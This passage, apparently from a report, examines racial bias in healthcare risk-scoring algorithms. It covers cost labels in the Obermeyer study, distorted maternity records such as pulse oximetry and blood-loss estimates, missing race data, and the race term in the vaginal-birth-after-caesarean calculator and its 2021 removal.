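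Leaving out race did not prevent this, partly because past spending contains much of the same information. If two patients have the same diagnoses but only one managed to see a specialist, that patient has higher past costs and probably gets a higher score.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when it is better to leave such an input out. Suppose that, among patients who are alike on all other inputs, those with a higher value of this one tend to have a higher label but are no sicker. Under fairly general conditions, a model without this input will then predict the label worse and illness better.

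They tested the idea on data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. The records are synthetic, to protect patients' privacy, but have approximately the same statistical patterns as the real ones. They compared two models that predicted future cost. One used all 150 inputs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, without past costs or demographic details. Whatever the number of places in the programme, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic conditions the following year. It also selected more Black patients. A developer who has only a cost label can therefore reduce the harm by choosing inputs more carefully, although that does not make cost a good label.

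The reasons for the difference in spending are less certain than the difference itself. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage during the study cannot explain it. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles that come with poverty, such as transport, childcare and inflexible jobs, and to the way doctors treat Black patients. In a randomized trial they cite, Black patients accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care when they were assigned to a Black doctor rather than a white one. Distrust of the health system may also contribute. The arithmetic above holds whichever explanation is right.

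### Changing the label

Cost is a plausible label because insurers record it for every patient, sicker people tend to cost more, and one aim of care management is to save money. But total cost is a poor measure even for that aim, because the programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies and hospital stays, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, without race, on a random two-thirds of the data. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They tested each model on the remaining third. The table shows how much of each outcome the 3% of patients each model scored highest accounted for, and how many of those patients were Black.

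| Label | Share of total cost | Share of avoidable cost | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted its own label best, and all three predicted the other labels reasonably well, so a developer could have defended any of them on accuracy. But the share of Black patients almost doubled from the first model to the last.

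The middle row weakens the business case for predicting total cost. For a health system that wants to prevent expensive emergencies, the model trained on avoidable cost captures more of that spending than the model trained on total cost, and it selects 50% more Black patients. Even the model trained on illness captured almost as much avoidable cost as the total-cost model (18.2% against 18.7%), so a hospital that chose patients by their health would have given up little of the programme's potential savings.

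### What the doctors changed

Doctors could have corrected the score, because the hospital asked them to consider enrolling every patient above the 55th percentile. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. To measure the doctors' contribution, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated enrolment based on the score alone, keeping the actual enrolment rate at each percentile but picking patients within it at random. In the simulation, 18.3% of enrolled patients were Black, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.83).

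The researchers then used their own illness model to select the patients with the most predicted conditions at each percentile of the original score, which raised the Black share to 26.9%. Compared with selection that ignored illness, the doctors' choices had raised the share by about a tenth as much. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health, regardless of the original score, would have produced a Black share of 29.2%.

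Doctors also did little to favour sicker patients of any race when choosing whom to enrol. Enrolled patients had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the sample. Patients picked at random from those with the same scores would have had 3.4%, and patients picked by predicted illness would have had 6.4%.

Doctors may not be entirely to blame for this. Enrolment also depended on the practice a patient attended, on not living in a nursing home and on continuous insurance, and the simulations could not include every such factor. Doctors also received a score that had already ranked the patients by cost. Still, the medical review at this hospital left most of the bias in place.

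### The manufacturer's test

After finishing the analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in this data had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients.

The researchers and the company then kept the same patients, inputs and fitting procedure but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84% by the paper's own counts (Chicago Booth's summary gives 86%). Some excess may have remained because cost was still part of the index.

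The new label had been tested but was not yet part of the product. The paper ends by describing an unpaid collaboration between the two sides to bring the improvements into a future version. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary from the foundation that funded the study, the researchers also offered other organisations free help removing bias from their algorithms.

The paper does not name the manufacturer. In a statement to the committee that oversees Medicare and Medicaid, US Senator Wyden (2024) identified it as Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group.

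### From chronic illness to pregnancy

The study covers one hospital and only patients with commercial insurance or Medicare. It has no Medicaid group, although Medicaid pays for a large share of American births. The patients' average age was 51, so few can have been pregnant, and the researchers counted chronic conditions rather than complications of pregnancy. They measured who qualified for extra care, but not whether that care improved anyone's health. Like the hospital, they assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most.

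The findings are still indirectly relevant to maternal deaths. Hypertension was active in 44% of Black patient-years and 29% of white ones, and Black patients had higher blood pressure than white patients with the same score. High blood pressure before pregnancy makes pregnancy more dangerous. A younger woman whose score was too low to qualify her for extra care could therefore conceive with uncontrolled blood pressure that a nurse might have helped her lower. This is an inference from separate findings, and the study did not track this sequence of events in any woman.

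The effect of a cost label is harder to predict in a programme for pregnant women. A woman who misses antenatal appointments costs less before the birth, which would lower her score. But severe complications and premature births are expensive to treat, and Black mothers have higher rates of both, so a label that included the bills for the birth and the newborn could raise Black women's scores. The direction of the error would depend on which bills the developer counted and over what period.

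### Cost labels since 2019

The industry's algorithms usually predicted cost when the study appeared. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a 2016 Society of Actuaries evaluation that judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

Five years after the study, Obermeyer (2024) told the same Senate committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". He added that many companies sold cost predictors as predictors of "health risks" or "health needs", and he wanted public programmes to refuse to pay for products with such labels. He is well placed to know, having worked with federal regulators and state attorneys general on the subject, but he also co-founded a company that evaluates algorithms. His testimony is good evidence that the practice continued after the study, but it does not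 list the products or give their number, so it does not show how common the practice is.

DHCS, California's Medicaid agency, published its plans for a new statewide scoring system in its *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026). The document lists a focus on cost and past use of services as one of the problems with existing tools. Until the state adopts a common system, each Medicaid plan has to use its own method of sorting members by risk, and many have relied on commercial products whose workings they cannot see.

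*Improving risk stratification using AI and social determinants of health* also reports that health plans and state Medicaid agencies have mainly used models based on insurance claims. These models don't necessarily predict cost, since claims can also be used to predict illness, as in the experiments above. But claims include the price of the care billed, so cost is the easiest label to take from them.

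Some developers now test cost models for racial bias in a way that would have missed the 2019 problem. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, which covers Medicaid patients, compares predicted and observed costs for each racial group. Optum's score did well on this kind of comparison. Finding the defect requires comparing the score with a measure of illness, which can be done without millions of records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that used 1,024 patients from the released data, half of them Black, to identify the least biased of the three labels.

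### Scores that select pregnancies

Insurers also use models to choose pregnant members for case management, in which a nurse advises a woman by phone and coordinates her care. The models with published details do not predict cost. *Closing the Gap in High-Risk Pregnancy Care Using Machine Learning* (Mozannar, Utsumi and colleagues, 2023) describes one developed with the case managers of a US insurer. The nurses said that calls helped most with gestational diabetes and gestational hypertension, so the researchers trained the model to predict diagnosis codes for those two conditions. Nurses reviewed the model's suggestions and decided whom to call.

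The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who had the event above a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Their model's AUC was 0.76.

Only 5.7% of the 12,243 patients were recorded as Black, and the insurer had no race on record for almost half. The researchers kept a fifth of the patients for testing, which would include about 140 women recorded as Black. If a quarter of them had one of the two conditions, the estimate of the model's sensitivity for Black women would be based on about 35 cases. The choice of label avoided the problem of predicting cost, but a test on data like these could miss a large error for Black women.

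Healthfirst, a New York insurer, uses its own models to refer the members at highest risk of a complicated pregnancy to a care manager. Healthfirst says the models find these members 52 days earlier on average than traditional methods. According to its *High-Risk Pregnancy Intervention*, the models can draw on more than 300 data points, mostly from claims. Whether such a model shares the defect of the 2019 score depends on which recorded quantity it uses as the measure of a complicated pregnancy.

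Analysts can also define high risk with a rule instead of a prediction. The actuarial firm Milliman's *High risk pregnancies in Texas Medicaid* (2025) counted a pregnancy as high-risk if the woman was under 16 or over 34, or had any of several listed diagnoses, including pre-eclampsia. It reported costs separately. A rule like this does not rank women by spending, but it misses a 30-year-old whose illness no doctor has diagnosed.

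California's new system has three models for pregnancy and the year after it, which DHCS built to predict harmful events. One covers events during pregnancy, one covers physical health afterwards (including the baby's), and one covers mental health and addiction afterwards. Their AUCs range from 0.71 to 0.85, and the model for events during pregnancy has the lowest. At the chosen thresholds, the models flag roughly 27% of pregnancies, including 44% to 51% of the women who go on to have an event. Between a quarter and a half of the flagged women have one.

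The agency also says the models perform acceptably across groups. As of April 2026, it had not decided whether to make the system official policy. A low score should have smaller consequences in California than in the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because the state already requires its Medicaid plans to assess every pregnant member.

For other adults, California also has models that predict who will fail to get recommended care. These models address the weakness of cost labels, which make a patient who rarely sees a doctor appear to be at low risk because the patient's costs are low. The agency did not build such a model for pregnant women, partly because its data on antenatal visits have gaps.

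## Gaps and distortions in the records a model learns from

A developer who predicts illness instead of cost still depends on what staff measured and wrote down. If a hospital takes fewer readings from Black women, uses an instrument that works less well on dark skin, or gives Black women less treatment for the same complication, its records will differ between Black and white women who are equally ill. A model will learn that difference as if it were a difference in health. Researchers have measured some of these distortions in maternity care, but others only in patients outside it.

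### Missing readings

A woman's blood pressure enters the record only if she comes to an appointment and someone measures it. In *Poster Session 4* (2026), a collection of conference abstracts, Griffin and colleagues report that between a third and a half of new mothers never attend a postpartum visit. This figure shows how sparse records are after a birth, but because it covers all mothers, it doesn't show how much sparser they are for Black women.

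Doctors distinguish long-standing high blood pressure from the kind that pregnancy causes by checking whether the woman had it before 20 weeks. If her first prenatal appointment is at 24 weeks, her record cannot show which kind she has.

Many formulas cannot calculate a score when a value is missing, so developers fill it in, often with the average or the last known value. If a woman's systolic pressure was 120 at her last appointment and has since climbed to 160, she may be scored as if it were still 120. Developers can instead use the fact that a value is missing as an input, since women who miss appointments may do worse. This works only if the hospital learns what happened to them. If a woman has a stroke at home three weeks after giving birth and an ambulance takes her to another hospital, the first hospital's records may show no complication.

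*Bias Delayed is Bias Denied* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Akpinar and colleagues that disparities tend to get worse when records are more complete for people who use a service more often.

### Oxygen readings that are too high

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates the blood's oxygen saturation from the light that passes through. An arterial blood sample is more reliable. Occult, or hidden, hypoxaemia is when the oximeter shows at least 92% but the blood sample shows less than 88%. According to *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, researchers reported differences in accuracy by race as early as 1990, and critically ill patients with hidden hypoxaemia have higher mortality and more organ failure.

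The systematic review *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* found that 17 of 18 retrospective studies reported some inaccuracy in pulse oximeters related to ethnicity, with a tendency to read too high in patients likely to have darker skin. The exception had only 194 patients. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* reports that hidden hypoxaemia was three times as frequent in Black as in white patients in two studies and twice as frequent in a third, but it also notes a study that did not fit this pattern.

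A small racial difference in average pulse oximeter error can leave hypoxaemia undetected more often in Black patients. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* compared 9,023 pairs of readings from 1,061 children. The oximeter read 4.3 percentage points too high in Black children and 3.5 points too high in white children, a difference of 0.8 points. But hidden hypoxaemia occurred in 9.6% of Black children's readings and 5.8% of white children's, because a small shift moves many readings across the threshold at which staff act. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* lists late treatment and premature discharge among the possible results.

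None of these figures come from maternity wards, and such comparisons can include only patients whose doctors ordered an arterial sample, who tend to be very ill. The link to childbirth is an inference from how staff use the readings. *Risk assessment tools to predict postpartum hemorrhage* (Ende, 2022) describes the Modified Early Obstetric Warning Score, which combines eight signs, including oxygen saturation. If the oximeter shows 95% and the true value is 87%, the score does not flag the woman's low oxygen.

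More training data would not correct this, since the model receives the same 95% reading for a woman whose oxygen is normal and for one whose oxygen is low. An early study cited in the review of skin pigmentation found that a target of 92% was reliable in white patients but that Black patients needed a target of 95%. An instrument that is accurate on all skin tones would be a better remedy than race-specific targets, because race is only a rough guide to skin tone.

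### Symptoms and descriptions in the notes

A woman may report a headache or breathlessness that nobody writes down. *Addressing the U.S. maternal health crisis* reviews studies in which participants often described clinicians failing to listen to Black patients and the stereotype that Black women can withstand more pain. Neither these personal accounts nor hospital records can establish how often clinicians fail to listen, since the accounts come from people describing their own care and a complaint that staff ignored may never be recorded.

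Sometimes staff record the symptom but do less to treat it. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Do racial disparities affect postpartum pain management?* describes a cohort in which Black and Hispanic women had higher pain scores after birth than white women but received fewer opioids. However, at the large academic hospital in *The impact of race on postpartum opioid prescribing practices* (2021), the number of opioid tablets did not differ between Black and white women, either on the ward or at discharge. A model that used painkiller doses to measure pain would therefore be biased in some hospitals and not in others.

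#### Negative descriptions

*A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Negative Patient Descriptors* examined the notes of 9,302 women who gave birth at two hospitals in Washington, DC, between January 2016 and March 2020. The researchers began with 15 words from an earlier study, such as "combative", "noncompliant" and "refuse". They used software to find related words in the notes, and two experts chose which to keep. The experts then read 1,874 sentences containing these words and marked those that described the patient negatively, so "patient is not combative" did not count. The researchers trained a form of logistic regression on the marked sentences and used it to label the rest.

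The notes of 444 women, about 5%, contained at least one negative description, and 70.5% of those women were Black. After adjustment for age, insurance and complications, the odds of a negative description were 2.05 times as high for Black women as for white women. They were 1.59 times as high for women on Medicare or Medicaid as for women with commercial insurance. Because negative descriptions were rare, the ratio of odds is close to the ratio of probabilities, so a Black woman was about twice as likely as a comparable white woman to have one in her notes.

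The study can't show how many of these descriptions were unfair. A nurse who writes that a woman is agitated may be recording a sign of low oxygen or low blood sugar, and the researchers did not exclude women with psychiatric illness or adjust for it. The true number of negative descriptions is probably higher than the study found, because the classifier missed more negative sentences than it wrongly flagged. It most often missed sentences in which a clinician doubted a woman's statement that she was taking her medicines.

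An early remark can be copied throughout a patient's record. The Washington researchers cite a finding that staff write only 18% of inpatient notes by hand, while software fills in or copies most of the others. A model that uses the notes could therefore treat one admission nurse's opinion as if several people shared it.

In *Poster Session 4*, Ahuja and colleagues at Yale matched each of 198 women who had severe maternal morbidity from 2018 to 2023 with a woman who did not. The women in each pair had the same race, insurance and type of delivery and were similar in other respects. Three reviewers read the records for evidence of interpersonal, internalised, institutional or structural racism. The odds of finding it were 1.96 times as high in the records of the women with severe morbidity (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.0).

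The association was clearer for structural and institutional racism than for personal interactions. The two groups also differed in food and housing insecurity, which reviewers might reasonably count as structural racism and which can damage health directly. A woman who nearly died also has a longer record, which gives reviewers more chances to find evidence of racism. The study does not show that words in a chart caused complications. Because the researchers matched on race, it also can't show whether evidence of racism is more common in Black women's records.

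In the Washington study, too, women with severe complications or a readmission had 1.40 times the odds of a negative description. A model trained on such notes could therefore learn to associate "noncompliant" with danger and give a woman described that way a higher risk score. A clinician who reads the same word may take her next complaint less seriously, and the Washington researchers cite a study that linked such language to less aggressive pain treatment.

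The effect of these notes on a large language model is still uncertain. The Washington researchers propose using language models only in future work, and the Yale group relied on human readers. Neither study tested whether a model summarising a chart would repeat a negative description, leave it out, or give less weight to the woman's symptoms because of it.

#### Incident reports

Reports of mistakes and near misses have a similar weakness. The Washington researchers cite studies in which staff reported harm and near misses more often for white patients than for Black patients. By contrast, U of T Engineering describes a study by Myrtede Alfred in which Black patients were over-represented among 528 reports from 476 deliveries at a hospital in the southeastern United States. The number of reports depends on both how often something goes wrong and how often staff report it, so either result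 could occur in a hospital where care was equally safe for both groups.

### Complications defined by their treatment

After a birth the womb has to contract to stop the bleeding. Its failure to do so, called uterine atony, is the most common cause of postpartum haemorrhage. Researchers often identify it from the drugs doctors give to make the womb contract. For example, Butwick, Carvalho and El-Sayed (2014), in *Risk factors for obstetric morbidity in patients with uterine atony*, counted women at 19 academic centres who had received methylergonovine or carboprost during or after a caesarean.

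In MDedge's *Digital algorithm better predicts risk for postpartum hemorrhage*, Holly Ende, an anaesthesiologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, says that when her team ran a model on atony cases identified from medication records, Black women appeared less likely to develop atony, which the team knew was untrue. The team found that the records missed more cases among Black women because those with atony were less likely than other women to get the drugs.

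MDedge does not name the study, but it is probably *Development of clinical risk-prediction models for uterine atony* (Ende, French and colleagues, 2022). The study defined atony as treatment with any drug for contracting the womb beyond routine oxytocin. It included 4,773 women with atony and 23,933 without, from one institution between 2010 and 2019. A model for use before labour had an AUC of 0.61, and one that added information from labour had 0.68.

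Ende and colleagues report that the models performed similarly for all races. That result is compatible with the defect Ende described to MDedge, because a Black woman who had atony but received no drug counted as a woman without atony both when the researchers fitted the models and when they tested them.

Some of the difference in drug treatment could reflect proper caution rather than undertreatment, because doctors avoid methylergonovine in women with high blood pressure, which is more common among Black women. Either way, a woman who bled and got no drug is missing from the developer's label.

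The same problem affects more severe bleeding. Ende's review sets out a four-level scale. A record of a drug to contract the womb defines the lowest level, a diagnosis code the second, a transfusion of one to three units or a balloon placed in the womb the third, and a transfusion of at least four units or a hysterectomy the highest. Only the second level rests on a diagnosis, and the others record treatment. Composite outcomes also depend on what staff do. The score that Ramos and colleagues used in *Oral Concurrent Session 1* (2025) counts three staff actions (transfusion, unplanned hysterectomy and admission to intensive care) along with rupture of the womb.

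The evidence on whether Black women get less treatment for severe bleeding comes from small numbers of patients. The review *Racial Disparities in Postpartum Morbidity and Mortality* cites a study of 365 women who all needed a transfusion. Black women's odds of then receiving more intensive treatment were 0.55 times those of white women, but the confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 0.98, so the true difference could be large or close to zero.

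The review also cites a much larger analysis of 360,370 women with a haemorrhage, in which Black women had more transfusions and hysterectomies. Severe complications occurred in 26.6% of Black women and 20.7% of white women. A model trained on transfusions would therefore probably still rate Black women at higher risk. But if some Black women who need blood do not get it, their scores are too low for their need.

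In *Poster Session 4*, Kern-Goldberger and colleagues report that, among women at high risk of pre-eclampsia in a large health system, Black women were consistently more likely than other women to have a prescription for preventive aspirin. Because Black women do not always get less treatment, a developer who uses a treatment as a label has to check the direction of the error for that treatment.

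### An error that the usual test cannot detect

As an invented example, suppose that Black and white women both have 20 complications per 1,000 births, but staff record 90% of those in white women and 70% of those in Black women. The records then show 18 complications per 1,000 births for white women and 14 for Black women. A well-fitted model that can distinguish the two groups, by race or by other inputs correlated with it, learns these recorded rates.

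| Per 1,000 births | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|
| True complications | 20 | 20 |
| Recorded complications | 18 | 14 |
| Predicted complications | 18 | 14 |
| Recorded ÷ predicted | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True ÷ predicted | 1.11 | 1.43 |

An auditor who has only the hospital's records calculates the fourth row and finds perfect calibration in both groups. The fifth row shows that the model underestimates risk for both groups, but by much more for Black women.

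Complications missing from the records change who gets care. If staff miss 10% of white women's complications and 30% of Black women's at every level of risk, each white woman's score is 90% of her true risk and each Black woman's is 70%. If the hospital sends an extra nurse to women who score 3% or more, a white woman qualifies at a true risk of 3.3%, while a Black woman has to reach 4.3%.

With equal numbers of Black and white women, a model that cannot tell the groups apart predicts 16 complications per 1,000 for each, which is too low by the same amount for both. But the records show 14 per 1,000 among the Black women, so in the audit the model appears to overestimate their risk. A developer who trusted the audit and recalibrated the model for each group would lower the predicted rate for Black women to 14 and create the bias that the audit was meant to find.

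### Data that would reveal the error

An auditor looking for the missing complications needs a measurement that does not depend on whether staff noticed or treated the problem, such as measured blood loss for bleeding. Katz, Khadge and Carvalho (2022), in *Comparing Postpartum Estimated and Quantified Blood Loss Among Racial Groups*, studied a New York hospital that stopped judging blood loss by eye in 2017. Staff began collecting blood in marked drapes, weighing soaked materials, and scanning surgical sponges with a camera that estimates their haemoglobin content. The researchers compared deliveries from the same six calendar months before and after the change.

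When staff estimated blood loss by eye, the median was 350 ml for both Black women and other women. When they measured it, the median was 430 ml for Black women and 348 ml for other women. These medians look like strong evidence that staff had underestimated bleeding mainly in Black women, but the figures for haemorrhage (a loss of more than a litre) fit that reading less well.

| Women with a haemorrhage | Judged by eye | Measured |
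|---|---|---|
| Black women | 10.3% | 16.9% |
| Other women | 6.9% | 11.6% |

If the true rates were the same in both years, staff judging blood loss by eye identified 61% of haemorrhages in Black women and 59% in other women. A model trained on the earlier records would have underestimated the haemorrhage rate in both groups by about the same proportion. But staff missed more haemorrhages among Black women, about 66 per 1,000 births compared with 47, because Black women had them more often.

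Only 34 Black women had a recorded haemorrhage in the first period, so the true figure could be much higher or lower than 61%. The two periods also cover different women. The caesarean rate rose from 37.9% to 44.5% among Black women but stayed at about 32% among other women, and women usually lose more blood in a caesarean than in a vaginal birth.

Laboratory results can serve the same purpose. *Uterine fibroids with heavy menstrual bleeding stratified by race* reported anaemia codes in the insurance claims of 4% to 7% of women, whereas earlier studies that measured haemoglobin suggested a rate of 20% to 40%. An auditor could compare haemoglobin before and after birth with the diagnoses in the chart, but only if staff test everyone. After the New York hospital changed its method, it required blood tests after birth only for women whose measured blood loss was above normal. If a hospital applied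 this rule to blood loss estimated by eye, it would not test the women whose bleeding it had overlooked.

An auditor can also have experts reread charts, but they have to include charts with no recorded complication. In the invented example, 986 of every 1,000 Black women have no complication on record, though 6 of those 986 had one. Among white women, 982 of every 1,000 have none on record, though 2 of those 982 had one. Reviewing 1,000 of these charts from each group would find about six missed complications among Black women and two among white women, a difference that chance could produce. The review would need several thousand charts, or it could start with the likeliest cases, such as women who stayed in hospital unusually long.

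Identifying complications after discharge requires records from outside the maternity unit. Insurers' claims show admissions to other hospitals, and death certificates show deaths that maternity staff never heard about. Both come from people other than those who wrote the maternity notes, but death certificates have the faults described earlier, and claims cover only the care a woman managed to get.

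### Late and missing race data

All these checks compare groups, so they fail if the hospital does not know each patient's group. In the New York study, race was missing for 290 of 7,618 deliveries (3.8%) and ethnicity for 1,288 (16.9%). The insurer whose pregnancy model Mozannar and colleagues described had no race on record for almost half its patients.

Race data can also arrive too late. Gosciak and colleagues used the records of 5.3 million adults at more than 1,000 primary-care practices in all 50 states, which include the date of every change. Race data arrived late for 73% of these adults, and at least 60 days late for more than half of them. The dates show when a practice's data reached the national registry, which may be after the patient reported their race, but an outside auditor would face the same wait.

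Patients whose race data arrived late were older, had more visits and were less healthy, so a quick audit leaves out many of the sickest people. Gosciak and colleagues showed this by repeating an assessment of the first quarter of 2018 as race data came in. Immediately after the quarter ended, race was available for 59% of patients. Once the data were complete, the share of patients with a hypertension diagnosis rose by 2.09 percentage points among Black patients and 1.88 points among white patients.

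The national gap between Black and white patients barely changed because the figures for both groups moved by nearly the same amount. Other comparisons changed more. In Arkansas, an early assessment showed almost no difference in hypertension between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the later data showed a gap of more than 5 points. At single practices, about the scale of a hospital auditing its own score, 13% of the estimates were wrong by more than 10 points.

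Analysts often fill in missing race from a patient's first name, surname and address. When Gosciak and colleagues tried this, the method identified Hispanic patients well (AUC 0.94) but American Indian and Alaska Native patients poorly (0.68). It also often overestimated how common the conditions studied were in minority groups. A maternity unit can avoid much of this guesswork by asking each woman her race at her first antenatal appointment, usually months before the birth.

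## Race as an input, and the calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean

Auditors need race data to check a score, but some developers have also made race an input, so that two patients who differ only in race get different results. The best-known race correction in maternity care was part of a calculator that estimates a woman's chance of giving birth vaginally after an earlier caesarean. From 2007 until 2021, it gave Black and Hispanic women lower estimates than white women of the same age, build and medical history.

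### The choice after a caesarean

A woman who has had one caesarean can often choose between scheduling another and going into labour in the hope of a vaginal birth. If labour stalls or the baby shows signs of distress, she has an unplanned caesarean instead.

Attanasio, Goff and colleagues (2025), in *Severe Maternal Morbidity by Race and Ethnicity and Birth Mode Among Individuals*, studied 72,836 Massachusetts births between 2012 and 2021 to women with one earlier caesarean. Severe maternal morbidity occurred in 0.5% of the women who gave birth vaginally, 0.7% of those who had a planned caesarean and 1.7% of those who had an unplanned one. These figures exclude women whose only sign of severe illness was a blood transfusion.

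Labour can also tear the scar on the womb. Ebell (2007), in *Predicting the Likelihood of Successful Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery*, cites a federal evidence review that put the resulting risk at 1.5 deaths of babies and 4.8 hysterectomies per 10,000 births. Each repeat caesarean increases the later risk of rupture, a misplaced or abnormally attached placenta, and hysterectomy, according to Foley, Blee and colleagues (2025) in *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Trial of Labor After Cesarean Attempts*. Guidance from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, *Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery* (2017), links vaginal birth to fewer complications in later pregnancies. A woman who wants more children therefore has more to gain from a vaginal birth.

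Fear of rupture helped push the share of women giving birth vaginally after a caesarean down from 28% in 1996 to 9.2% in 2004, according to Ebell. In published studies, between 60% and 82% of those who tried succeeded, but that range was little help in estimating any one woman's chance.

### The 2007 formula

The calculator came from the Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units (MFMU) Network, a federally funded group of academic hospitals. *Development of a nomogram for prediction of vaginal birth after cesarean delivery* (2007) used records from 19 centres. The researchers selected women with one earlier caesarean who had gone into labour at term with a single, head-down baby. They used only facts that a doctor knows at the first antenatal visit. The result is a logistic regression, p = 1 / (1 + e^−w), where p is the predicted chance of a vaginal birth and

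w = 3.766 − 0.039 × age − 0.060 × BMI − 0.671 (if Black) − 0.680 (if Hispanic) + 0.888 (if any earlier vaginal birth) + 1.003 (if a vaginal birth since the caesarean) − 0.632 (if the reason for the caesarean could recur)

Body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A labour that stopped progressing counts as a reason for a caesarean that could recur, but a breech baby does not.

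Two hypothetical women, one white and one Black, are both 30 with a BMI of 30 and no earlier vaginal birth, and both had a caesarean because their babies were breech.

- White woman: w = 3.766 − 1.170 − 1.800 = 0.796, so p = 68.9%
- Black woman: w = 0.796 − 0.671 = 0.125, so p = 53.1%

Two published figures agree with these coefficients. For a 30-year-old white woman with a BMI of 25 and a breech caesarean, the formula gives 75%. *Does Information Available at Admission for Delivery Improve Prediction of Vaginal Birth* (Grobman, Lai and colleagues, 2009) reports the same figure from the 2007 model. *Reexamining the use of race in medical algorithms* (Kimani, 2024) gives a sample score that falls from 64.5% to 48.2% when race is included, and a coefficient of −0.671 produces exactly that drop.

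Being recorded as Black lowered a woman's score as much as 11 extra points of BMI or 17 extra years of age did, and slightly more than a first labour that had stopped progressing. The effect in percentage points depended on the rest of her history. If the two women had each had a vaginal birth before the caesarean, their scores would be 84% and 73%, a gap of 11 points instead of 16. If each had also had a vaginal birth since the caesarean, the gap would be 5 points.

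The size of a race coefficient also depends on the calculator's other inputs, because it measures the difference in outcomes that those inputs leave unexplained rather than a fixed property of the women. Grobman and colleagues built a second calculator for use when a woman arrives to give birth, adding inputs such as pre-eclampsia, the state of the cervix and whether doctors were inducing labour. In that version, the coefficient for Black women shrank from −0.671 to −0.460, while that for Hispanic women grew from −0.680 to −0.761.

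### How clinicians used the number

A second analysis by the MFMU Network encouraged hospitals to use the score as a cutoff. Among women who scored below 60%, those who attempted a vaginal birth had complications at twice the rate of those who scheduled a caesarean. *Automating Racism* (Rubashkin, Asiodu and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is a relative risk and that the absolute risks are small.

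Rubashkin and colleagues interviewed 17 clinicians and 31 patients at four sites in 2019 and 2020 and recorded 14 antenatal visits. An obstetrician at one site described a policy of doing a caesarean if the score was under 63% and offering a choice if it was over. Under that rule, a 30-year-old white woman whose previous caesarean was for a breech baby, and who had no earlier vaginal birth, would be offered the choice with a BMI of up to 34, while a Black woman of the same age and history would have needed a BMI of 23 or less.

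One site that used cut-offs changed its electronic records so that clinicians had to assign each patient to a quarter of the score range before finishing her notes. The site wanted to find clinicians who might be wrongly supporting low-scoring women. Some doctors resisted. One supported a Black patient with a score of 12% through an induction that a colleague had questioned, and the patient gave birth vaginally.

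Patients did not always know that a calculator was involved. A Black woman with a score of 25% recalled that when she asked about a vaginal birth, her obstetrician immediately told her that they would schedule a caesarean. The doctor listed her weight, race and age only when she pressed for reasons. Another patient, with a Hispanic mother and a white father, scored 40% as Hispanic and 56% as white. Her obstetrician encouraged her to choose white because choosing Hispanic would lower her score.

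Interviews can't show how common these practices were, and most of the interviews took place at two Californian hospitals without cut-offs. A national survey of nurse-midwives by Thornton, Liese and colleagues (2020), *Calculators Estimating the Likelihood of Vaginal Birth After Cesarean*, provides broader evidence. It found that clinicians in midwifery settings used the scores more often to discourage labour than to encourage it. Of the nurse-midwives surveyed, 40% said that the doctors they worked with required the calculator, and 21% reported cut-offs that ruled out or discouraged an attempt.

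Rubashkin and colleagues' study of 31 patients cannot establish their conclusion that the calculator led to fewer attempts at vaginal birth among Black and Hispanic women. In Massachusetts, 38.4% of Black women with an earlier caesarean went into labour, compared with 27.5% of white women. The calculator could still have discouraged some Black women. Foley and colleagues cite a New York study in which Black and Hispanic women were more likely to prefer an attempt, so even more of them might have tried if their scores had been higher.

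### The 2021 revision

Vyas and colleagues challenged the race terms in 2019. In Kimani's summary, they argued that a lower score could steer Black and Hispanic women towards surgery and so add to existing inequalities. Vyas and colleagues also noted that the MFMU researchers had left out marital status and type of insurance, although both had been related to success when the model was developed. Most versions used in other countries have no race term. *Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment in the Vaginal Birth After Cesarean* (Cron, Shapiro and colleagues, 2024) reports that one foreign adaptation worked better without ethnicity.

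In 2021 the MFMU Network published a calculator that omits race and ethnicity and includes a question about high blood pressure. ACOG told its members about it that December. The network has since revised the admission calculator in the same way. According to the MFMU Network's *Vaginal Birth After Cesarean* website, both calculators still use data from births between 1999 and 2002, and their results should not be the only basis for a decision.

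#### Accuracy without race

Cron and colleagues cite a study of a racially diverse population at one urban hospital. In that study, the new calculator predicted births more accurately than the old one, which had underestimated success among Black and Hispanic women. Rubashkin and colleagues cite another study suggesting that removing race may not affect accuracy.

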